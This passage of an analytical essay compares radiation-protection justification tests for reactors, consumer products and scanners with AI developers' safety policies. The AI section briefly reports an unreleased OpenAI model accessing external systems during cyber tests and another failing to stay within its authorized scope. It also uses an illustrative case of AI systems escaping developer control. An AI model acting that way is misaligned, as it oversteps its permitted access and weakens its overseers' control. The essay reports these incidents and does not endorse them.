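| Rolls-Royce SMR | Justified, 2026 | Planned for Wylfa |

The UK government has approved every reactor design it has ruled on. Its 2025 review lists the three earlier approvals and mentions no refusal.

### The case against a separate step

The taskforce behind that review considered the separate justification decision largely useless. It found that the process can add up to two years "without any apparent upside", because the safety, environmental and planning authorities later examine the same issues in more detail. Each application costs the environment department about £750,000 and the developer up to the same amount. The taskforce described the published decisions as mostly general summaries of the benefits of nuclear power, with standard passages about the law and the reactor. It did not think a project with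 planning permission and a nuclear site licence could plausibly fail the justification test.

This argument is persuasive about safety but less so about benefit. The later authorities examine how a reactor affects its workers, its neighbours and the environment. They presume that the country needs nuclear power, because that is national planning policy. If the government abolished the separate step, that policy would become the justification. This may be sensible for water-cooled reactors, because their benefits and risks are similar from one design to the next. As the taskforce pointed out, the manufacturer of a new CT scanner does not have to prove that medical imaging is worthwhile.

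The requirement to assess each reactor separately comes from a ministerial determination in 2009, not directly from the regulations. The taskforce recommended treating all light water reactors (those cooled by ordinary water) as a justified class. It also wanted a law under which planning permission, a site licence or completion of the second stage of the regulators' design review would count as justification.

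The UK Government agreed with the aim in March 2026. It promised to help Great British Energy – Nuclear apply within six months for a single determination covering all light water reactors, and to consider new legislation if simpler procedures did not go far enough. It said it was working to "secure an early determination that light water reactors are justified". The environment secretary is formally independent of the energy department, but it is hard to see how she could refuse an application that her own government had announced along with the result it wanted.

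The plan to put all light water reactors in a single class is also in tension with the Rolls-Royce decision, which came out on the same day, according to Truman in *Rolls‑Royce SMR receives positive justification decision*. In that decision, the environment secretary ruled that the small reactor was a new class of practice because it differed from the large pressurized water reactors that Britain had already justified. A single class requires her to decide that such differences do not matter. The guidance lets her draw classes broadly or narrowly, so she could defend both positions, but that freedom gives her considerable control over when the test applies.

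### The United States

American law has no separate justification decision for reactors. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) asks whether a plant would adequately protect public health and safety and whether it is consistent with national security. An applicant does not have to prove to the safety reviewers that the country needs the plant's electricity.

The NRC also conducts an environmental review, which weighs a proposed reactor's benefits against its costs. Federal environmental law requires the NRC to study the reactor's effects and reasonable alternatives to it. This review is closer to ICRP's test than the safety review is, and it goes further than the British process in considering alternatives. The reviews are becoming more standardized. In April 2026, the NRC's *Generic Environmental Impact Statement for Licensing of New Nuclear Reactors* set out findings that reviewers can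 apply to many new reactors, so that they need not repeat the analysis for each. State governments can also decide whether they need a plant and whether it is affordable. The Supreme Court confirmed this in 1983, when it upheld California's moratorium on new reactors because the state had an economic reason for it.

There is a good case for this division. Voters can remove politicians who misjudge the future price of gas or the value of energy independence, and investors who misjudge a plant's prospects lose money. ICRP took a similar view before it had a justification principle. Ban quotes ICRP's first numbered publication, which said that nobody could yet strike a proper balance between risks and benefits and that "the final decision rests with each country".

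Another argument is that a regulator that has to judge whether reactors are worthwhile may come to feel responsible for their success. The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and critics accused it of sacrificing safety to promotion. In 1974, Congress split the agency and gave the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) only the regulatory role.

Developers also abandoned AP1000 and ABWR projects in Britain because they could not make them financially viable, although ministers had justified both designs. Investors had stronger reasons than ministers to examine P closely.

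But investors ignore harm that they won't have to pay for. British and American law both limit the liability of nuclear operators, and the British limit is far below the tens of billions of pounds that a large accident could cost. Victims or taxpayers would bear the rest. Subsidies make investment decisions even less reliable as a test of a reactor's worth, and almost every new British nuclear project depends on state support. Markets are therefore useful for testing whether a reactor is worth its ordinary costs, but not for testing whether it is worth a small chance of disaster. For that question, the American system relies on the NRC's safety standards and on elected officials' decisions about nuclear power in general.

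The British justification decision for the Rolls-Royce SMR, a conventional type of reactor, took 20 months. The NRC took 18 months to review the construction permit for TerraPower's reactor in Wyoming, a new type cooled by liquid sodium. These times do not compare the complete licensing systems, because TerraPower still needs permission to operate and British regulators were also reviewing the safety of the Rolls-Royce design during the same period. But they do suggest that the justification decision, a high-level statement of benefits and harms, should have taken less time.

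### The 2025 presidential order

On 23 May 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which told the NRC to reconsider its reliance on the linear no-threshold model (LNT) and on ALARA, the duty to keep doses as low as reasonably achievable. The order described both as flawed. It asked the NRC to consider fixed radiation limits instead, and to finish revising its regulations within 18 months, by November 2026.

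The order could affect justification as much as optimization. If the NRC decided that doses under some limit cause no harm, a plant that complied would have a Y of zero in normal operation, and it would be justified if its benefit exceeded its other costs. X would also fall, because operators would spend less on protection. For power stations, the fall in X would probably be larger than the fall in Y, because the estimated harm from routine discharges is already small. The decision could also reduce the estimated harm from accidents, where much of the predicted cancer comes from low doses to many people.

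None of this would be based on new evidence that low doses are safe. The choice of model is partly a policy decision, so an administration may reasonably want less caution. It should then say that it accepts a possible risk in exchange for cheaper electricity, instead of assuming there is none. Accepting that risk is a judgement about justification.

Another part of the order moves American practice closer to the British approach. It directs the NRC to consider the benefits of nuclear power to the economy and national security when it licenses reactors, along with safety, health and the environment. The NRC would then have to consider both benefits and risks, a task Congress had largely withheld from it since 1974. But the order does not require the NRC to publish a comparison of the two or to identify any reactor whose benefits are too small. The instruction could therefore make approval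 more likely without creating a real test of whether a reactor's benefits outweigh its risks.

The NRC says it has cut its projected licensing schedules by about 40% and its staff hours by about 35% while continuing to meet safety standards. It credits both the order and a 2024 act of Congress. Radiation standards have been slower to change. In April 2026, the NRC described its wider review under the order as still in progress. That July, the Energy Innovation Reform Project's *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation* (2026), a think-tank report that generally supports reform, recommended that the agency assess the value of ALARA. This is a more cautious request than the president's, since an assessment could conclude that ALARA is worth keeping.

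### Why there are so few refusals

The British approvals could mean that the justification decision is a formality, or that weak proposals are dropped before a minister can refuse them. Preparing an application can cost £750,000, officials can ask for more information before a decision, and a trade association has little reason to propose a design that would embarrass its members.

Four approvals are too few to show whether ministers apply a strict test. If one in five applications would fail the test, ministers would still approve four in a row 41% of the time. If half would fail, they would do so about 6% of the time. The four designs are also all light water reactors, and ministers approved them for much the same reasons, so the record is closer to one decision than to four independent ones.

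The applications that dropped out are only weak evidence that the justification test filters out designs. Newcleo left because of issues with plutonium and funding. The vendors of the ESBWR and the ACR-1000 dropped out of the design review before any minister had weighed the designs' benefits and harms. There is no sign that any of these vendors left because they expected to fail the justification test.

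The decision documents are more informative than the count. A minister who was seriously prepared to refuse a reactor would need some idea of how expensive its electricity or how likely an accident would have to be to justify refusal. The Rolls-Royce decision sets no such threshold. It leaves the cost of electricity, the final doses and the details of accident safety to later authorities, none of which will reconsider the overall balance of benefit and harm. The cancelled consultation and the promise to secure a favorable ruling for all light water reactors also suggest that the government regards the answer as settled.

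The approvals may still have been right. A country whose elected government has decided to build nuclear power stations will probably find that a competently designed reactor does more good than harm, and the known radiation doses support that view. But the Sellafield MOX plant, the only approved project here that has run its full course, was a clear mistake. The test failed to stop it even though its economic prospects were disputed from the start. Ministers did not reopen the decision when output fell to a tiny fraction of the forecast, and the plant closed only after losing its customers.

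## Case records: consumer products and security scanners

Approving a reactor means weighing electricity, jobs and the risk of an accident. Nobody needs an inquiry on that scale to decide whether toys should contain uranium. For uses like this, ICRP replaces the weighing with a list. Paragraph 210 of Publication 103 names exposures that authorities should regard as unjustified "without further analysis", unless there are exceptional circumstances:

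- adding radioactive substances to food, drinks, cosmetics, toys, jewellery and similar products, or irradiating such products in a way that makes them radioactive;
- X-raying people for employers, insurers or courts without a clinical reason;
- screening groups of people who have no symptoms, as clinics do when they sell whole-body CT to healthy customers.

The second and third entries have their own exceptions. An X-ray for an employer or court is acceptable if it is expected to reveal something useful about the person's health or support an important criminal investigation. Screening is acceptable if its expected advantages make up for its costs and radiation detriment, which is the ordinary net-benefit test. The entry on products has only the general clause about exceptional circumstances, and ICRP gives no example of what would count. In practice the list shifts the burden of proof,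 so somebody who wants to sell radioactive jewellery has to explain why the case is exceptional before anyone studies its benefits.

### Why a list can change the answer

The list saves work, but it rejects some products that would pass the net-benefit test. Suppose a glowing toy gives a child 1 microsievert (µSv), a thousandth of a millisievert, each year. At ICRP's 5.5% per sievert, each year's dose adds a cancer risk of about 1 in 18 million. If avoiding a cancer is worth $10 million, as in the earlier worked example, the expected harm is 55 cents a year. A child who likes the toy probably gets more than 55 cents' worth of enjoyment from it each year.

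One defence of the list is that radioactive material adds almost nothing to the fun of a toy. Another is that children swallow things, and no regulator can supervise what happens to a toy after somebody buys it. But the list also reflects a value judgement that amusement and decoration are poor reasons to expose people to any radiation.

The International Basic Safety Standards (2014) similarly rule out adding radioactivity to anything people eat, drink, inhale or put on their skin. They also rule out "frivolous" uses of radiation in products such as toys and jewellery, and using radiation to make images of people for art or publicity. The word "frivolous" leaves room for argument. A brooch coloured with uranium is clearly frivolous, but a key ring lit by radioactive tritium gas is easier to find in the dark, so its maker can claim that the radiation serves a purpose. IAEA's 2016 guide for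 regulators, *SSG-36 Radiation Safety for Consumer Products*, mentions such key rings among the novelties on sale around the world.

### The rules for other products

Products that are not on the list must pass the test. The IAEA guide says that a trivial risk does not by itself justify a product, but that the benefit can be small if the risk is trivial. Benefits include saving lives, convenience, security and quality of life. High-intensity lamps, for example, contain small amounts of krypton or thorium. They give three to five times as much light per watt as halogen lamps and last up to ten times as long, and each adds at most about 1 µSv a year to anyone's dose. The guide cites no published national decision that the lamps are justified, and regulators seem to have assumed that they are.

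Once a regulator finds a product justified, it can exempt the product from further control if nobody is likely to receive more than about 10 µSv a year from it, or more than 1 mSv in an unlikely event such as a fire. Ten microsieverts corresponds to a cancer risk of about 1 in 1.8 million. Justification needs to come first because, as an official quoted in the IAEA news item *Radiation Safety for Consumer Products* said, it is "virtually impossible" to control how people use and dispose of these products after buying them.

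The IAEA guide recommends that regulators consult a panel of consumer groups, manufacturers, academics and officials, so that the decision reflects more than the regulator's own taste. It also says that regulators are not responsible for setting social norms, and that consumers will decide whether a product is useful. These two pieces of advice are hard to reconcile, because if sales prove that a product is useful, every product that sells has a benefit and the regulator has only the dose left to judge.

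### Products with little or no benefit

Shoe-fitting X-ray machines show that sales can be a poor measure of usefulness. From the 1920s, shoe shops in the United States, Britain and elsewhere let customers, many of them children, see the bones of their feet inside a new pair of shoes. Surveys of American machines around 1950 found that a typical viewing gave the feet a dose of roughly 100 mSv. ICRP now recommends a limit of 50 mSv a year for the skin of members of the public. Shop assistants worked beside the machines all day. A measuring stick and a thumb on the toecap did the same job, so the machines mainly benefited the shops, which used them to attract families. Pennsylvania banned the machines in 1957, more than thirty years after they appeared, and other states followed over the next decade or so. ICRP did not yet have a justification principle, and shops had installed the machines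 without any authority first asking what they were for.

Radioactive lightning conductors lasted even longer. Manufacturers believed that a radioactive source would ionize the air around the rod and protect a larger area, and builders installed these rods in many countries from the 1930s. Engineers had doubts by the 1960s, and experts now widely accept that the source adds no protection. The people below receive very little radiation because the rods stand high on roofs. The greater danger is that a building with too few rods is poorly protected against lightning. Many countries have run removal programmes since 1970, but many rods are still in place. The mistake was in the estimate of the benefit, V, so measuring doses more carefully would not have revealed it.

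More recently, in December 2021, the Dutch nuclear safety authority warned the public about ten radioactive products, including pendants, a bracelet and a sleep mask. Sellers had promoted such products as sources of healthy "negative ions" or as protection against 5G mobile networks. Ionizing radiation creates ions in the air, so part of the advertising may have been true, but there is no good evidence that the ions help anyone or that people need protection from 5G. The authority said wearing the products for long periods could cause harm. It told the sellers it knew of to stop selling them, and told owners to put them away and wait for instructions.

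The Dutch authority easily decided that these goods were unjustified but had more trouble finding them. According to the IAEA's leaflet for regulators, *Consumer products*, many products reach the market without the national regulator's knowledge, particularly through online sales, and there is no global system for countries to recognize each other's justification decisions.

### Smoke alarms

An ionization smoke alarm contains a speck of americium-241, whose radiation lets a small current flow through the air between two electrodes. Smoke disturbs the current and sets off the alarm. In the 1970s, an expert group at the Nuclear Energy Agency considered whether these alarms were justified, and the IAEA guide reproduces its reasoning. In 1972, fires killed between 3 and 57 people per million, depending on the country. The group assumed that installing alarms everywhere would prevent about 20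 deaths per million people each year.

It put the dose to a householder at about 1 µSv a year. For a million people, that implies about 0.055 cancers a year, so alarms would prevent some 360 deaths for each cancer they caused. A later British assessment found that somebody who sleeps eight hours a night two metres from an alarm with the maximum permitted source would receive only 0.07 µSv a year. At that dose, alarms would prevent about 5,000 deaths for each cancer they caused.

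However, this compares an ionization alarm with no alarm. Optical alarms, which detect smoke with light, contain nothing radioactive. The expert group still wanted both types on sale because it thought a combination gave the best protection. Ionization alarms traditionally responded faster to fast-burning fires, and optical alarms to smouldering ones.

France reached the opposite conclusion. It had banned ionization alarms in private homes in 1966, but companies and public buildings had about seven million of them at more than 300,000 sites. The French Nuclear Safety Authority found that newer optical and heat detectors could warn of fire just as early, so accepting the radiation risk, "however slight", no longer improved safety. Orders issued in 2011 and 2012 prohibited ionization alarms in new systems and required owners to remove existing ones over ten years.

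The French argument is right in principle, but the radiation risk is so small that the argument works only if the two types of alarm perform almost identically. In a country of 65 million people, each sleeping near an alarm, the British dose estimate implies about one cancer every four years. If ionization alarms saved even one more life than optical ones in that time, they would still be worth having. The standards France relied on recognize the performance of the newer detectors, but they can hardly show that the two types save the same number of lives to that precision. Waste is a better argument for the French policy. Careless removal and dumping pose more risk than alarms on the ceiling, and each new alarm adds to the problem.

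The IAEA guide includes France's decision as an example, but its general advice is that regulators reviewing a product should not treat the arrival of a radiation-free technology as the deciding factor. Australia still accepts these alarms. Its radiation regulator, ARPANSA, describes them in *Ionising radiation in consumer products frequently asked questions* as important safety devices and calls the dose to a household negligible.

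Substitutes often replace radioactive products before any regulator has to decide on them. ARPANSA reports that lens makers stopped adding thorium to camera glass in the late 1980s, and lanthanum has replaced it almost everywhere. Manufacturers of gas lantern mantles have mostly stopped using thorium too.

### Irradiated gemstones

Irradiation can deepen or change a gemstone's colour and raise its price. Gamma rays leave no radioactivity in the stone, but neutrons from a research reactor and some electron beams turn its impurities into radioactive atoms. These atoms serve no purpose, unlike the americium in a smoke alarm, and the stone is an adornment, so it seems to belong on ICRP's list.

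A footnote in the Basic Safety Standards allows brief activation if the finished product is no more radioactive when it goes on sale than before treatment. Most of the radioactive atoms decay quickly, but manganese-54 has a half-life of 312 days and caesium-134 one of 752 days. A stone would need about 20 years in storage to lose 99.9% of its caesium-134. Stones on sale therefore usually retain a little extra activity, and the IAEA guide concludes that the practice falls among those "deemed to be not justified", though in the same paragraph it leaves the final decision to each country. A regulator reviewing an existing trade should consider jobs, markets and how long the colour lasts, as well as doses.

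Some countries ban the irradiation of gemstones and others permit it, but irradiated stones are sold even where the practice is banned. In the United States, which permits it, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses the companies that first distribute reactor-treated stones, and later buyers need no licence.

American policy on consumer products dates from 1965, when the Atomic Energy Commission said that approval would depend on the dose and the product's apparent usefulness. It would generally accept a product if users were likely to receive only a small fraction of the dose limits, and would weigh the benefits more carefully if they might receive more. The statement described the benefit of radioactive toys, novelties and adornments as possibly marginal. The NRC revised the statement in 2014. One of its regulations also denies exemption to self-luminous products that are toys,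 adornments or mainly frivolous. The NRC therefore refuses a ring that glows with tritium but licenses the sale of a ring set with reactor-treated blue topaz, even though the topaz's radioactivity is less useful than the tritium's. The topaz may well give a lower dose.

Doses from properly stored stones are small. The danger comes from suppliers who sell too early. According to the IAEA leaflet, skin burns from handling or wearing such stones "are not uncommon". This is a practical reason to license the existing trade, since a ban that traders ignore protects nobody, but it would have been a weak reason to start the trade.

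### X-rays for somebody else's benefit

Officials sometimes X-ray people to find drugs, estimate a refugee's age or check for stowaways. The person exposed may gain nothing and may end up in prison. IAEA's *Justification and optimization* says that justification is less well established for this kind of imaging than for most work with radiation. The Basic Safety Standards rule out X-raying people to detect theft. They also treat X-rays to detect smuggling, or for employment, insurance or legal purposes, as normally unjustified. Governments can make exceptions to this second rule after considering the benefits and harms of using the procedure and of not using it.

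The same three questions apply as in medicine: whether the use is acceptable at all, whether it is acceptable in a particular place, and whether this person should be exposed. A low dose does not settle any of them. A dental X-ray to estimate age delivers only about 2.5 µSv, but the methods may be too inaccurate to show whether somebody is over 18. If so, the X-ray has little value to the authorities and could lead them to treat a child as an adult. A hospital X-ray of a suspected drug courier delivers 1 to 2 mSv, which can exceed the annual limit of 1 mSv for members of the public. But it gives a fairly clear answer, and may save the courier's life if a packet is leaking.

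In 2004 the British Home Office published an unusually explicit calculation for scanners that look for people hidden in lorries and freight containers. The Home Office assumed that each scanner would find 1,000 people a year and give each of them 2 µSv. Including doses to staff and bystanders, it valued the radiation harm at £1,012 per scanner per year. Finding stowaways could save lives, since some had suffocated or arrived in very poor condition. The Home Office valued each life saved at £1.6 million, so a scanner would offset its radiation harm if it saved one life in about 1,600 years.

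The Home Office found the scanners justified, and on radiation alone it was surely right. But its comparison left out the cost of the machines and staff. It also did not count the benefit of enforcing immigration rules, which was the scanners' main purpose. People hiding in a lorry also cannot consent to a scan or ask for another method.

### Airport scanners

Airports around the world considered X-raying passengers after 25 December 2009, when a man on a flight from Amsterdam to Detroit tried to set off explosives hidden in his underwear. Metal detectors cannot find explosive powder. A backscatter scanner aims a weak X-ray beam at the body and forms an image from the rays that bounce back. The image shows objects under clothing but not inside the body.

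ICRP had already said in 1971, after a series of hijackings, that X-raying some airline passengers could be justified. The proposal it considered capped the dose at 10 µSv and covered only passengers on whom other methods had found an unexplained object, and they could choose a search instead. Backscatter scanners gave about 0.1 µSv for a front and back scan, which is a hundredth of that cap and about what a passenger receives from cosmic rays in two minutes of flight. Somebody scanned 200 times a year would receive 20 µSv. But airports wanted to use the scanners on large numbers of people who were not under suspicion.

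The collective dose looks less trivial. Airports handled about five billion passengers a year at the time. Scanning all of them would have produced 500 person-sieverts a year, or about 25 expected deaths at ICRP's rounded coefficient. ICRP warns against this kind of calculation. Taken at face value, though, it means the scanners would need to prevent the loss of one airliner with 250 people on board every ten years to offset the expected radiation deaths.

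Nobody could show whether the scanners would prevent attacks. Attacks on airliners are rare, a deterred attacker leaves no trace, and governments keep detection rates secret. In March 2010 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for the US Congress, said it remained unclear whether body scanners would have detected the Detroit device. Researchers from three American universities later bought a used backscatter machine and reported in 2014 that they had hidden a pistol and simulated plastic explosive from it. Their results suggest that the scanners mainly stopped people who didn't know how the machines worked. That may still have been useful, since many attackers are careless, but it isn't a measured benefit.

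Governments disagreed about what to do with so little evidence. The Czech nuclear safety office rejected licence applications, and Germany's radiation protection office said it would do the same. In the United States, the Transportation Security Administration installed the machines. A committee of federal agencies had written guidance in 2008 on when to screen people with radiation, but no law specifically required a justification decision.

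In November 2011 the European Commission set common rules for body scanners and allowed only those that do not use X-rays, citing the protection of health. The Commission's scientific advisers concluded the following year that the risk to an individual passenger was negligible, but the exclusion remained. The exclusion was still defensible because airports could use millimetre-wave scanners, which use radio waves and carry no known cancer risk.

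Millimetre-wave scanners had drawbacks as a substitute. They raised so many false alarms in a trial at Hamburg airport that Germany's interior ministry postponed their wider use in 2011. The German radiation office also considered the evidence on their health effects incomplete, and preferred passive scanners, which emit no radiation.

American airports stopped using backscatter scanners in 2013 because of privacy rather than radiation. The machines showed screeners a detailed image of each passenger's naked body. Congress required software that marks suspicious objects on a generic outline instead, and the manufacturer could not supply it in time. Millimetre-wave scanners already had such software. It would therefore be a mistake to cite the US withdrawal as a finding that the radiation was unjustified.

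### When authorities refuse

| Case | Claimed benefit | Dose | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoe-fitting machines | Better-fitting shoes | Roughly 100 mSv to the feet per look | Banned by American states from 1957 |
| Smoke alarms in France | Early warning of fire | At most 0.07 µSv a year in a bedroom | New ones prohibited and old ones withdrawn from 2011–12 |
| Irradiated gemstones | Colour | Normally below 10 µSv a year | Banned in some countries, licensed in the US |
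| "Anti-5G" pendants | Protection from 5G | Harm possible after long wear | Dutch sales stopped in 2021 |
| British freight scanners | Finding stowaways | Up to 2 µSv per scan | Justified in 2004 |
| Airport backscatter scanners | Finding hidden explosives | 0.1 µSv per passenger check | Excluded by the EU in 2011, removed in the US in 2013 |

Dose explains little of this pattern. France withdrew smoke alarms that gave less radiation in a year than one airport check, while for decades shops used machines that gave a million times that dose. Authorities rejected a use of radiation most readily when its benefit was imaginary, as with the pendants, or when something else could do the job, as with airport scanners and French smoke alarms. In those cases they did not need to put a value on security or a human life.

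Products became harder to refuse once people owned them. France needed ten years to remove smoke alarms that it no longer considered justified, and bans on irradiated gemstones have not kept them out of shops. This is partly rational. A regulator can be right to tolerate a product that it should never have approved, because money already spent should not affect the decision, as with the construction cost of the Sellafield MOX plant. An installed smoke alarm is already paid for and still detects fires, while removing it costs money and can expose the person who does it to radiation.

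The American airport scanners were an exception. The government withdrew them within months, but it owned every machine and had a replacement ready. The Dutch authority had to ask pendant owners to come forward and could not know how many there were.

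## Documents: how AI developers and laws weigh benefit against risk

AI developers mostly decide for themselves whether to release a system, under safety policies they wrote. The European Union, California and New York have passed laws about these policies, but none of these jurisdictions has an official who first decides whether a type of AI model is worth having, as the British environment secretary does for reactors. How close each policy or law comes to a justification test depends on whether anybody must show a benefit, who judges it, what they compare the system with, and whether they can reject the system.

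### Anthropic's risk-benefit determination

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has the most explicit requirement on benefit. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which reached version 3.4 in July, it publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. The report must explain whether, and if so why, Anthropic believes "the identified risks are justified by corresponding benefits". The policy's introduction states the broader aim of ensuring that "the benefits of our models exceed their costs". This aim is very close to ICRP's requirement of a positive net benefit, but the policy gives no method for estimating benefits or costs.

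Anthropic weighs the benefits and risks of its own AI. Its staff draft the report, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, approve it. In some cases the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the board and has no financial stake in the company, must also approve it. At least 200 employees can read the unredacted report, which gives critics inside the company a chance to object. British law, by contrast, requires the minister who rules on a reactor to be functionally separate from anyone promoting it.

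The determination can also come late. A Risk Report covers models already in public use, and Anthropic does not publish one with each new release. If it releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it must publish an analysis of that model's risks, but not of its benefits. Customers may therefore rely on a model for months before Anthropic explains why the benefits justify the risks.

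The policy allows Anthropic to conclude that the benefits do not justify the risks, but it does not specify what would happen next. Anthropic promises to delay development or deployment in only two situations, and neither promise depends on how beneficial the model is. Both situations involve models that could replace its research staff or roughly double the pace of AI progress. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. If every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures, Anthropic will wait until its own are at least as good.

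Anthropic can still stop in other circumstances. According to its log of changes to the policy, an April revision clarified that the company may pause whenever it considers this appropriate (Anthropic, 2026). Any company has that freedom, but a justification test would oblige Anthropic to stop when the benefit was too small.

In the previous version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep risks "below acceptable levels". The company did not have to show a benefit, but it had to meet this standard whatever its competitors did. The 2026 rewrite added a comparison of risks with benefits but dropped the unconditional promise. Radiation protection uses both a net-benefit test and limits on individual risk.

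### What the Risk Reports justify

In February 2026, Anthropic published its first Risk Report, which covered Claude Opus 4.6 and its less capable models. The report discusses benefits on four pages (87–90). The overall risk assessment and the risk-benefit determination together take up less than a page, since the next section and the appendices also begin on page 91.

A short conclusion can still be sound. The bigger difficulty is that the benefits section, headed "Benefits from Anthropic's operating as a frontier AI company", largely describes the benefits of having Anthropic in the industry. Its three strategic themes are especially beneficial uses of AI, making safety practices practical, and informing the world about AI. These may be real benefits, and a company that builds advanced models can probably influence its rivals more than one that only comments on them. But the same argument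 could support almost any model the company released, much as the value of electricity could support any power station. To justify Opus 4.6 itself, Anthropic would have to estimate how much benefit it adds beyond the Claude models that customers already had.

The August 2026 report reached the same favorable conclusion. According to a news report republished by Webull, Anthropic said its models still pass its "societal cost-benefit test". The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, welcomed that the report addresses both the absolute risk from Anthropic's models and the risk they add to that already created by rivals.

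Between the two reports, Anthropic changed one of its thresholds for biological and chemical weapons. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the old threshold covered AI that could "significantly help" people develop novel weapons, and the new one covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic acknowledged in August that its models may give relevant attackers significant help, but found that they do not meet the new threshold. Anthropic says the new threshold tracks the danger better, which may be true. But changing the threshold does not change the danger, so a genuine comparison of benefit and risk should give the same answer under either one.

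METR (2026), an outside non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, reviewed the February report's section on the risks of automated research. In that section, Anthropic argued that the risk was very low because Opus 4.6 could not easily do the work of the company's entry-level researchers. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* explains that this judgment about the model's abilities rested mainly on a survey of 16 Anthropic employees, because the model had already reached the top of most of the relevant tests.

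Nobody has to check the benefits in the same way. Anthropic requires its external reviewers to have experience in evaluating dangerous capabilities, but not in estimating a model's value to society. A reviewer could still dispute the benefits, since reviewers may disagree with any key claim in a report. In April 2026, the Trust gained the power to order an external review, but according to The Next Web it did not do so for the August report.

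### Risk compared with what rivals do

Anthropic defines a marginal risk analysis as an argument that its systems pose relatively less risk given "the risks unavoidably posed by other AI systems". It allows such arguments because it sees a collective action problem. If a careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research and influence policy.

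How much this matters depends on the kind of risk. Suppose five companies sell equally capable models, and a terrorist group with access to any one of them has a 1% chance of building a devastating weapon. If one company withdraws its model, the group can use another, and the risk stays at 1%. Each company can therefore truthfully report a marginal risk of zero, although the five models together create the entire 1% risk.

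Now suppose that each of the five companies' systems independently has a 1% chance of escaping its developer's control and causing a catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 4.9%. If one company withdraws, this falls to about 3.9%, so its marginal risk is nearly 1%. The comparison with rivals is therefore a much better excuse for selling a product that attackers could get elsewhere than for running a system that might itself cause a catastrophe.

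A company should measure risk and benefit against the same baseline, whichever one it chooses. In the first example, most customers of the withdrawn model could switch to one of the other four, so they would lose little. A company that measures its risks against a world full of rival systems, but its benefits against a world without AI, will nearly always find that the benefits outweigh the risks.

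Anthropic's rules guard against this to some extent. If the company finds that industry-wide risk is high and relies partly on a marginal argument, it must analyse its competitors and describe "the benefits, if any," of keeping its models or advancing the frontier. It must also report what it has done to raise public awareness and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role, the board and the Trust must approve the report. The policy therefore requires its most detailed account of benefits only when risk is already high. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by an AI governance research centre, notes that the reports give Anthropic a way to signal concern about risk across the industry.

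### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

OpenAI's main safety policy is its Preparedness Framework, whose April 2025 version covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI systems that improve themselves. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) said this policy "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. It also published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which applies relevant parts of the policy to catastrophic risks as defined in California law and systemic risks as defined in European law.

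OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels of dangerous capability. If a model reaches the lower level, High, OpenAI must have safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm before it deploys the model. At the higher level, Critical, it also needs them during development. An internal group advises on whether the safeguards are good enough, and the company's leaders decide. They can refuse a release because the remaining risk is too high, but they do not have to find that the model has any particular benefit to approve one.

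OpenAI may also relax its own requirements if another developer releases a comparably dangerous system without comparable safeguards. Before doing so, it must judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and it must announce the change. It must also remain more protective than the other developer. Claiming that someone else would have released the model anyway would not be enough to meet these conditions.

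Google DeepMind uses a similar structure in the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework. When a model reaches one of the framework's critical capability levels, a corporate governance body must judge the safety case adequate before the model's general release. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use.

Elsewhere, in its 2018 AI principles, Google promised to go ahead with an application that could do real harm only if it believed the benefits would "substantially outweigh the risks". The word "substantially" makes this promise more demanding than ICRP's test. The 2025 revision kept a similar commitment. But Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, call the 2018 promise a very vague risk threshold, because everything depends on how Google applies it. A safety case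 deals with risk, so reviewers could finish assessing a dangerous model without considering the promise.

Meta's Frontier AI Framework, from February 2025, calls for a halt to development if a model would uniquely enable a catastrophic outcome and Meta cannot reduce the risk enough. A model does not uniquely enable an outcome if an attacker could already achieve it with another tool. Meta's leaders would therefore have less reason to stop as similar systems spread, even if the total danger had grown.

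### The decision to release GPT-6 Astra

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that an unreleased model, GPT-6 Astra, had reached its policy's Critical level for cybersecurity. Less than two weeks later, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that the company considered its safety rules outdated and was rewriting them. OpenAI had also paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, after an unreleased model accessed external systems during internal cyber tests.

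On 1 September, OpenAI said in its statement *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. It began releasing the model two days later. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber functions.

The reported reasons for these steps concern what Astra can do and how well OpenAI can control it. OpenAI promoted the model's usefulness in its launch announcement, claiming leading results in cybersecurity and other fields, but a high test score is not an estimate of benefit to society. No reported reason for the release compares that benefit with the risk of a serious attack.

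The restrictions do imply a judgement about benefit. Most customers have no use for advanced hacking tools, so withholding these functions removes much of the danger but little of the value. OpenAI has in effect treated one model as two practices and approved them on different terms. This is a better use of subdivision than the one ICRP warns about. It is harder to judge whether the defenders who receive the restricted functions will prevent more damage than attackers could cause if they gained access too.

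Later that month OpenAI shelved its plan to release a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October. According to Reuters, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests. Developers can therefore decide against releasing even a product that is nearly ready for sale. OpenAI based its decision on how the model behaved, as a nuclear regulator might refuse to license an unsafe reactor without considering the value of its electricity.

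### European law

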